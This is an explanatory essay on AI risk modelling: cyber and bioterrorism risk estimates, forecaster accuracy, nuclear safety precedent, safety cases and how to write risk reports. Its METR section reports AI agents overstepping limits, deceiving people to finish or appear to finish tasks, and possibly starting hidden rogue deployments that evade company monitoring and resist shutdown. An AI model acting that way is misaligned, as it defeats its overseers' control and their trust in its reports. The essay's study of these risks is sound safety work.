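The same research group, SaferAI, later modeled nine complete attacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each attack, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. They first set a baseline for a world without useful AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. Then they estimated how each factor would change as AI models solved harder tasks.

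Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then held a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and answered again. In this form of the Delphi method, the discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end.

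In each run of the simulation, the computer picked one expert at random and drew every value from that expert's ranges. This preserves the links between an expert's answers. Someone who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect larger ransoms, and combining one expert's estimate of attackers with another's estimate of ransoms would hide that connection.

A single scenario needed about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI from late 2025 raised the expected yearly loss above the baseline, with the largest rise in phishing.

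In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell. One explanation in the paper is that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. Another is that the language model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the high values and lowered the mean. Part of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore come from differences in how the two sets of estimators described their uncertainty.

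The ransomware scenario for small businesses was used to compare human and simulated experts directly. Their probability estimates differed by only 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers, by up to 70 percent. Because these gaps multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high. The results for the other eight scenarios may well be too low for the same reason. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also compared language models with human panels, found that both of its simulated panels estimated the size of ransoms to be below its pre-AI level.

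Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their models leave out improvements in defence and assume that criminals can get around an AI model's safeguards. Their distributions describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so they don't give the chance of an exceptionally bad year. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such extremes separately, and accept that decision makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

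For now, they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results could help defenders set priorities. That seems reasonable, because an error that inflates every estimate equally would make the total wrong without changing which step of an attack most needs a better defence.

By July 2026 researchers were trying to build common safety thresholds on this method. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) adds a multiplier for how a developer releases its model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for vetted users, and possibly higher if the company publishes the weights. The baseline is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so even the harm that has already happened is uncertain by a factor of ten. Victims reported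 only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues call their other inputs illustrative, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

### Estimating the risk of an epidemic

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research institute, had already published numbers for biology, with very wide ranges. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors:

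- the number of people with the relevant education and money
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share who would also get past practical obstacles such as screening and the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimated these figures from case studies, data on natural epidemics, interviews and a survey, and then asked what would change if AI passed two tests. AI would pass the first by enabling an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and the second by helping them produce attack plans that a panel of judges rated satisfactory. The estimates assume no new safeguards, and the brackets show 90 percent ranges.

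| | Baseline | If AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that people with less training are less likely to try. Changing two factors together can also add more expected deaths than the sum of their separate effects. If 10 percent of science graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000.

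Each run of the simulation produces an expected number of deaths, and the headline figure of 14,000 is the median of those results. The mean is higher, as it was for the ten invented attempts. If the results roughly follow a lognormal curve, a common shape when several uncertain factors are multiplied, the mean would be about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. A report should say whether it is giving the median or the mean.

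*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that asked directly for total probabilities. In the survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at diagnosing failed experiments.

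Each of these answers is one point on an exceedance curve, and the survey also measured how much experts thought safeguards would lower the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median forecast was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A government given only the accurate summary "high risk, reduced by safeguards" wouldn't learn that experts expected these two measures to remove most of the added danger.

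### How accurate are the forecasters?

One uneventful year can't confirm either a forecast of a 0.3 percent chance or a rating of "very low". But researchers can check the smaller predictions used to make the estimate, and experts have done badly on two of them.

Most people in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already matched it when the researchers tested the model that April.

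The other check used the laboratory trial with 153 novices that found no significant benefit from AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people beforehand what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
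| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |

Five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so chance could have affected the results. Even so, the true success rate with AI was probably no higher than about 13 percent, half the median forecast. The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them.

Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. An estimate that combines the two could be about right only because the errors cancel, so being about right wouldn't make it trustworthy. It would be better to also ask the same experts for short-term predictions and publish how those turned out. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18 percent for an epidemic in 2028,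 compared with 0.3 percent for the whole group.

When the forecasters learned the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, and the median of those estimates was 0.7 percent. A developer could publish similar conditional estimates, so that readers would know how much the next test result should change their minds.

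### What averaging does to disagreement

The median of 0.3 percent hid wide disagreement. A quarter of the forecasters in that study put the chance of an epidemic at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

The choice of average matters when expert opinions differ widely. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, but the mean is 2.2 percent, and the highest estimate accounts for nine tenths of the mean. The mean is the correct probability to use if each expert is equally likely to be right, while the median is safer if the highest estimate is probably a mistake. Readers need to see all five estimates because the numbers don't show which of these is true.

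Forecasts of existential risk from AI show the same pattern. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5 percent, their mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ran only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Replacing human experts with language models would make the uncertainty look much smaller. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so their closer agreement isn't evidence of greater knowledge.

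An average can also describe an opinion that nobody holds. In a survey that Righetti used, people split into two groups over whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic. If half of a group of experts says 5 percent and half says 95 percent, the mean is 50 percent, and a reader would think the experts were unsure when they were confident but disagreed.

Combining experts' ranges can also hide their disagreement. Eleven reviewers gave estimates for Righetti's model, and some of their 90 percent ranges didn't overlap. Righetti summarised each group by taking the median of its low estimates and the median of its high ones. If three experts give ranges of 0.001 to 0.01 percent, 0.01 to 0.1 percent and 1 to 10 percent, this method produces a range of 0.01 to 0.1 percent, which leaves out the third expert's much higher estimate. SaferAI's method of drawing from one expert at a time would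 keep all three ranges. The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's results, but the reviewers had read Righetti's estimates first, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers met most of these problems fifty years ago. In 1975 the US government published the Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. Its analysts traced how equipment and operators could fail at two power stations, and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's summary used exceedance curves to compare 100 reactors with other dangers. It put the chance that an accident at one of these reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteorite. The study estimated that its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

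The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It also said the summary described the full study poorly. But the group thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more.

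In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it didn't regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident revived interest in the study's method. In 1988 the commission asked for every plant to be examined for weak points in a similar way, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using such analyses alongside its traditional engineering rules.

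The reactor study's total was its least reliable result, and its comparison of different routes to an accident was probably its most useful. This supports SaferAI's advice on how to use its own numbers. Totals for AI risk are likely to be even less reliable, because reactor engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, while AI analysts lack comparable records and must also account for attackers who adapt to safeguards.

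### How readers use numerical uncertainty

A good distribution is useful only if readers can act on it. In 2012 the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published three experiments in which people played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each simulated night, they could pay to salt the roads or risk a much larger penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only a forecast of the lowest temperature, while others also saw the chance of freezing. Those who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions overall, both about when to salt and about when to save the money. They also trusted the forecast more, and forecast errors discouraged them less from acting.

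In 2018, Fernandes and colleagues tested ways of showing uncertainty by asking people when they would leave to catch a bus. The best display showed 50 dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time. People could judge their chance of missing the bus by counting the dots before a given minute. With this display, they earned 97 percent of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than with no information about uncertainty, and their results varied less. A cumulative curve, which is closely related to an exceedance curve, did nearly as well, and both did better than a written probability.

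Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In 2020, Van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on this question with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range.

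These results are encouraging, but decisions about buses are very different from decisions about pandemics. In the road and bus experiments, people made the same kind of decision repeatedly and saw what happened, so they could learn what a 20 percent chance meant in practice. Ministers and chief executives don't get that practice with catastrophes. The graph that worked best is also unsuited to very small probabilities, because showing a 1 in 10,000 chance with equally likely dots would take 10,000 dots. The experiments on trust didn't test decisions, and a modest range around an unemployment figure is very different from a range of 0.15 to 13 percent for an epidemic. Similar experiments with officials and invented AI risk reports would provide much better evidence.

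### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The most common objection to reporting probabilities is that nobody can know the probability of something that has never happened, and that printing "1.0 percent" makes a guess look like a measurement. Experts have long argued over whether such methods suit terrorism at all. The usual reply is that a rating such as "very low" depends on the same guess. A company that refuses to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would prevent a $100 billion disaster is acting as though the chance of that disaster were below 1 in 1,000, or as though other people's losses counted for less than its own. It makes that judgement even if it only calls the risk "very low", and readers interpret such words very differently.

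The reply is right about decisions, since someone must make them even when the evidence is poor. Murray and colleagues add that numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two people who both say "low" may never discover that one expects ten times as many attackers as the other.

A choice can be clear even when the range of estimates is very wide. Righetti values a life at $8.75 million, a figure from the US emergency agency FEMA. Suppose AI has passed both of Righetti's tests, and a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would prevent a tenth of the deaths. At the bottom of the range, 1,200 deaths a year, it would save 120 lives worth $1.05 billion, so it is worth buying at almost any death toll in the distribution. If it cost $20 billion a year, it would be too expensive at the median of 14,000 deaths but well worth buying at the mean of nearly 60,000. The decision at that price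 depends on the tail of the distribution, so the government would have good reason to study the most pessimistic assumptions before choosing.

The objection applies much more strongly to a number reported without its range. Most people who hear that experts put the risk at 1.5 percent will never learn how much the experts disagreed, just as many readers of the Reactor Safety Study saw only its summary. The Lewis review also shows that ranges can be falsely precise. Analysts should widen them to allow for mistakes in the model as well as in its inputs, and round their results. For example, "about 1 in 100, but possibly 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10" is a better summary of Righetti's estimate than 1.05 percent.

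*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that a cautious assessor can use the upper end of a range, while someone who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use the lower end. With a range from 0.15 to 13 percent, that choice could matter more than anything the analysts learned from testing. A regulator should therefore decide in advance which figure counts, whether the mean or a particular point near the top of the range. Even the top of the range covers only the routes to harm that somebody thought to include.

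## Describing how harm could happen

Every risk estimate rests on somebody's idea of how the harm would happen. In a scenario account, an analyst spells out that idea by describing who causes the harm, what they start with, which steps they take and how it ends. For each step, the analyst records what the AI model adds, which safeguards could stop the attack and what anyone would notice.

Suppose four experienced fraudsters want to extort money from a group of hospitals. They have $50,000, basic computing skills and an account with a public AI model, but they have never broken into a network.

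| Step | What the model adds | Safeguards | What someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick an employee into giving up a login | Little, since the group already writes convincing messages | Extra login checks at the hospitals | Staff report odd messages |
| Get from that employee's account to the patient records | Most of the skill the group lacks | The developer's misuse filters, and barriers between parts of the hospitals' network | Suspicious requests to the model, and logins at strange hours |
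| Lock the records and demand payment | Little, because criminals can buy the software | Copies of the records stored offline | Everyone notices at once |

If the hospitals have good offline copies, they return to normal within three days. If they don't, they turn ambulances away for a month and some patients die.

Someone told only that this attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year would miss most of what is useful in the description. The developer can use it to see that its filters matter most at the second step, and that stopping the model from writing emails would achieve little. It also shows the hospitals that offline copies limit the damage however the attackers get in.

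The account also depends heavily on the assumption that the group can't hire a hacker. If it could hire one for $20,000, the marginal risk from the model would be close to zero. Readers can tell what evidence should change the conclusion, such as a trial in which novices using the model kept failing to cross a realistic network. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this kind of work is valuable even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions, gaps in the evidence and the steps where an attacker is likely to get stuck.

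### Tracing the pathway

An analyst who starts from a model's abilities tends to find only the harms that those abilities bring to mind. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, therefore recommend a method they call risk pathway modelling. Assessors trace causes forward from a system's knowledge, abilities and access, and backward from harms to society, writing down their assumptions as they go. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends borrowing two similar tools from nuclear power and aviation: event trees, which branch forward from a first event to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which branch backward from a failure to its possible causes.

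In the hospital example, working forward from the model's hacking skill leads to the break-in. Working backward from "the hospitals can't treat patients" might reveal that they all buy their records software from one supplier. An attack on the supplier would get past the barriers inside every hospital, and an analyst who only worked forward could easily miss it.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) breaks each of six risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps between them and marks where people could intervene. A capability score would not show how these opportunities differ between risks. With cyberattacks, developers can limit the model's abilities, defenders can strengthen their systems, and others can limit the damage afterwards. In a gradual loss of control, AI takes over so much work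 that people can no longer support themselves. The hazard in that case is generally capable AI, which most people want, so much of the protection has to come later, from how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

Chin acknowledges that each flowchart covers only one scenario and has no probabilities. The flowchart for a sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction. Chin explains that people who argue this risk is serious usually treat catastrophe as the default outcome of building a superintelligence and don't spell out the physical steps.

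### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, considers one possible step towards catastrophe: whether AI agents used inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without any human knowing or agreeing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, read the models' raw written reasoning and see private information about how staff used and monitored them. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

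METR organised its evidence by the agents' means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions the agents can take, motive is whatever might lead them to try, and opportunity is the chance that an attempt would get past the safeguards. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. Where progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

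To assess motive, METR collected real incidents, including some that the companies reported privately. It rated each one for how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it tried to deceive people. Agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or tried to deceive people to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. So the step from cheating on a task to running a hidden operation is probably the least certain part of the account.

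On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring this reasoning was likely to work.

METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but that they lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

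A grade of "low" would have hidden the reasons for this conclusion. The main obstacle to a large rogue deployment was the agents' limited ability, and METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Readers also knew to stop relying on the finding about monitoring if a new model could do hard tasks without written reasoning.

The conclusion has gaps too. One reader could take "plausibly" to mean 5 percent and another 50 percent, as the experiments with climate phrases suggest. The conclusion also doesn't include an estimate of how likely a rogue deployment would be to cause a catastrophe. And because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, readers can't tell which one had the weakest safeguards.

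The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and they could remove private information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the removal highly relevant to the conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR disclosed all this and called for clearer standards. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

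### Arguing that harm won't happen

A scenario account can be useful if it describes a single route to harm well. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It is harder to write than a scenario account because one serious route to harm left open can defeat it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

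A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, with an argument for why that evidence is good enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three kinds of argument. A developer might argue that the system can't cause the harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent it (control), or that the system wouldn't try (trustworthiness). These correspond closely to METR's headings of means, opportunity and motive. A system needs all three to cause harm, so in principle one solid argument is enough. METR's conclusion about large rogue deployments was mostly an inability argument.

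*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety cases aren't meant to map every scenario or to estimate how likely and severe the harms are. It argues that developers should do that work separately and use the results as evidence in the safety case.

Feakins and colleagues, who specialize in conventional safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In one published example, a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. AI researchers also tend to write the case after the model is finished, whereas the argument that an aircraft is safe to fly relies on careful decisions made throughout its design as well as on test flights. A developer that relies on finding no problem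 at the end risks producing what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

The comparison with aircraft has limits, because nobody designs an AI model part by part. But developers choose what to train a model on and how, and they could explain how those choices reduced its dangerous abilities.

A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore worries that it is too early to talk about auditing safety cases. At least for loss of control, a well-organised safety case written today could still depend on tests whose meaning experts dispute.

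### How detail makes a story convincing

Each extra step makes a story less likely. If an attack has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have, the attack succeeds only 33 percent of the time. But readers often find a story more believable as it gains detail.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known evidence for this in 1983. The year before, they had questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely, because it is one of many ways for the first to happen. Yet the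 average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the version with the invasion, which gave people a reason for the break.

Psychologists have argued about this "conjunction fallacy" ever since, mostly using a puzzle about a fictional woman called Linda. In one version, 85 percent of students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer objected that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and that the mistake is rarer when the question is about numbers of people. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that effect with a question about heart attacks. The error rate fell from 65 to 25 percent when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description rather than what percentage did.

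A 2021 replication with 1,032 participants again found the effect for Linda, and found no support for the idea that people misread the word "and". It found no effect in a similar puzzle about a man called James, so the fallacy seems to be real but to depend on the story. The forecasters' results are more relevant to risk reports than either puzzle, because each analyst saw only one version and gave a number, much as a reader of a single scenario would. A developer could reduce the problem by asking its experts how many times they would expect the event to happen in 1,000 similar years.

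### What readers don't miss

Leaving a scenario out of a list can mislead readers as much as adding detail to a scenario. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start, with six main causes and a branch for "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

| Branch | Full tree | Tree with three causes removed |
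|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 53% | 86% |
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism | 39% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

With three causes missing, the "all other problems" branch should have risen to about 47 percent because it now included them, but it rose to only 14 percent. Professional mechanics did better, but still gave the branch only about half of what it should have had.

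Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some people might have moved the missing causes to a related branch rather than simply forgetting them, for example by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. That could explain part of the result, since the branches of a car's electrical system overlap. However, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found a similar bias that year among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might do badly, and attributed much of it to people overlooking causes they weren't shown.

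Readers of an AI risk report are in a worse position than the mechanics, who had seen many broken cars. When Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, few readers could name a ninth, and most will probably assume that the list includes every important one.

### Stories against statistics

Persuasion research suggests that a number sometimes has more influence than a vivid scenario. A 1997 meta-analysis by Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss found statistics slightly more persuasive than stories. In 2015, Simon Zebregs and colleagues combined 15 studies and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do.

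Traci Freling and colleagues' 2020 analysis of 61 studies may explain part of this. It found that statistics were generally more persuasive than stories, but stories were more persuasive when the subject was a severe threat, people's health or the readers themselves. Dangerous capability reports are mostly about severe threats, so their scenarios may well persuade readers more than their numbers do. But most of this research tested messages for patients and consumers, and officials who read risk reports for a living may respond differently.

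### The case for leaving out probabilities

Some climate scientists deliberately describe scenarios without saying how likely they are. In 2018 Theodore Shepherd and colleagues defended these "storylines", which they defined as physically consistent accounts of how past events unfolded or future ones might. Climate models disagree about how winds over Europe will shift as the world warms, and averaging the models can produce a moderate forecast that matches none of them. A scientist can instead describe several possible shifts and work out how each would affect rainfall.

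Shepherd and colleagues gave several reasons for using storylines. People understand risk better when they can picture an event. A city can start from its own weak point, such as a flood barrier, and work backward to the weather that would overwhelm it. Storylines also help separate sources of uncertainty, and they let scientists explore extreme but possible outcomes without inventing a precise probability.

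Critics had already objected to an earlier use of the approach, in which scientists take a storm's wind pattern as given and estimate how much worse warming made the storm. Peter Stott and colleagues warned in 2016 that scientists using this method will almost always find that climate change contributed, because warmer air holds more water. The method could therefore overstate the contribution, and it doesn't show whether such storms have become more or less common. If warming also made the wind pattern rarer, the overall danger could have fallen. Supporters reply that scientists understand the effects of heat much better than changes in wind, so an estimate of the overall probability may be too uncertain to be useful.

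Whether scenarios are enough without probability estimates depends on the decision. A hospital doesn't need the probability of each kind of cyberattack to see that offline backups would help against most of them. But a government that can afford to prevent only one of two disasters needs to know which is more likely. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that AI risk scenarios without estimates can't support decisions that involve real trade-offs.

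AI scenarios also lack the main protection that storylines have against becoming fiction, which is that physics limits how much rain a storm can produce. No comparable law limits what an attacker will attempt or how a new model will behave, so writers have much more freedom to make an AI scenario as frightening or reassuring as they like.

### What to print beside a scenario

A scenario should come with an estimate of how likely its whole category of events is. The chance that four fraudsters with $50,000 attack one particular group of hospitals is close to zero, but a government needs to know the chance that any low-skilled group does serious damage to any hospital. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore includes a step for working out how a modelled scenario relates to the broader category it represents.

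*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group should write detailed scenarios and a separate group, with experience in insurance, should estimate their probability and cost. American insurers already do something similar when the government gives them an imaginary terrorist attack and asks what their losses would be. Separating the jobs prevents writers from assessing their own scenarios, but it doesn't remove the effect that Tversky and Kahneman found, because the estimators still read the details. They could avoid some of it by estimating the probability of the category before they read the scenario, and the cost afterwards.

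The list of scenarios also needs an explicit entry for everything else, with its own estimate, since readers won't allow for what is missing. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has. Writing more scenarios shrinks the last group but never shows that it is empty. A developer could use its own record to estimate this entry. Suppose six of the ten serious incidents since its last report matched a listed scenario and four did not. If it now puts the listed scenarios at 0.6 percent in total, 0.4 percent is a reasonable first guess for everything else. The guess is rough, because catastrophes may not resemble the smaller incidents that come before them, but it is much better than leaving readers to assume zero.

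Finally, evaluators should explain how they chose their scenarios. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, and that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Adding detail to each scenario doesn't fix this, and can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

Central banks still have the same difficulty. Staff at the US Federal Reserve Board have routinely set alternative scenarios beside their main forecast since the mid-1990s. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) finds that the picture of risk depends mainly on which scenarios and assumptions the staff choose, and that most scenarios disappear after a short time. AI developers could list the scenarios they rejected and why, and carry the same core set from one report to the next. If they drop a core scenario, they should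 explain why, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the danger has passed or the developer has stopped looking at it.

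## Writing the report and checking it

A layered report can serve both a minister with a few minutes to read it and a reviewer with several weeks. The first page gives the verdict and the information readers need to act on it. The full test results and arguments follow, for anyone who wants to check the verdict or weight the results differently. Details too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish go in an annex for regulators and outside reviewers.

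Most readers will stop after the first page, so it has to make sense by itself. A developer can write it in seven steps:

1. List the options, including delay and further testing, and what each would cost.
2. Pick the two or three scenarios that carry most of the risk, and add an entry for everything else.
3. Estimate how likely the harm is and how large it would be, with ranges. State the period, the kind of release and the baseline.
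4. Compare the options at the central estimates, then again at the ends of the ranges.
5. Say how good the evidence is and what nobody has tested.
6. Write down which findings would reverse the choice, and the date on which the report expires.
7. Write the headline as an action, much as the SSVC decision trees for software flaws end in an instruction to repair now or wait.

The developer should write the headline last, even though it goes at the top of the page. Someone who starts from "low risk" may spend the other six steps looking for reasons to support it.

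### A worked page

Model B, from the earlier comparison of two models with the same score, has a 10 percent chance of causing 500 units of harm and otherwise causes none. Suppose each unit is $1 million, and the danger is that criminals will use the model to break into computer networks. The first row below is a one-line verdict, and the other rows are the page that could replace it.

| Line | Invented report on Model B, dated 1 March | Who uses it most |
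|---|---|---|
| Old verdict | "Cybersecurity risk: low." | Everyone, for lack of anything else |
| Headline | Don't release yet. Spend three weeks testing Model B against defended networks, then decide. | Company leaders, the public |
| Options | Average cost over a year, counting harm: release now, $50 million. Add safeguards now, $40 million. Test first, $32 million, if the test misses one dangerous model in ten and wrongly flags one harmless model in five. | Company leaders, regulators |
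| Likelihood and size | 10 percent chance (range 5 to 20) that the model can cross a defended network without human help. If it can, a public release adds about $500 million of damage in a year (range $300 million to $1 billion), compared with models already on sale. If it can't, the release adds almost none. | Regulators, the public |
| Main scenarios | People with no hacking skill extort money from mid-sized firms: $300 million of the $500 million. Break-ins at software suppliers spread to their customers: $150 million. Everything else: $50 million. | Customers, safeguard engineers |
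| Evidence | Moderate. The model crossed 9 of 12 practice networks, but none had defenders. Two outside teams disagree about whether the skill would carry over. | Outside reviewers |
| Not tested | Defended networks, attacks lasting more than a day, and a version of the model without its training to refuse. | Outside reviewers |
| What would change this | If the model crosses any of five defended networks, add safeguards before release. If it crosses none, release it. If the test turns out to miss half of all dangerous models, skip it and add safeguards now. | Company leaders, regulators |
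| Expiry | 31 May, or earlier if the model gets new tools. | Customers, regulators |

A score of "Low" isn't false, since Model B is probably harmless. But it encourages the company to release the model now, the most expensive of the three options, and readers wouldn't learn from it that a useful test exists.

The ranges show how much the advice depends on guesswork. Testing first is still the cheapest option if one estimate is at either end of its range and the other is in the middle. If both are at the bottom, the company should release now, at an average cost of $15 million compared with $21 million for testing. If both are at the top, it should add safeguards now, for $70 million compared with $76 million. Testing first would cost only $6 million more than the best option in either case, while releasing now would lose an average of $200 million if both estimates are at the top.

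A regulator who thinks the company has exaggerated the cost of safeguards can substitute another figure and redo the comparison. A mid-sized firm can see that it is a likely target and check its backups, whether or not it buys the model. If a model poses several dangers, the report needs a page for each, and the company should base its release decision on the strictest headline.

### Questions for an auditor

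A developer can fill in every line of such a page and still mislead people, so someone has to check it. An auditor can answer the first questions below from published documents but needs access to the company's records and staff for the later ones. Several of the questions overlap with STREAM, a reporting checklist that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025).

1. What does the grade mean? The sign of trouble is an undefined grade, because no evidence could ever show it to be wrong. The auditor can give two people the definitions and the same evidence, and see whether they choose the same grade.

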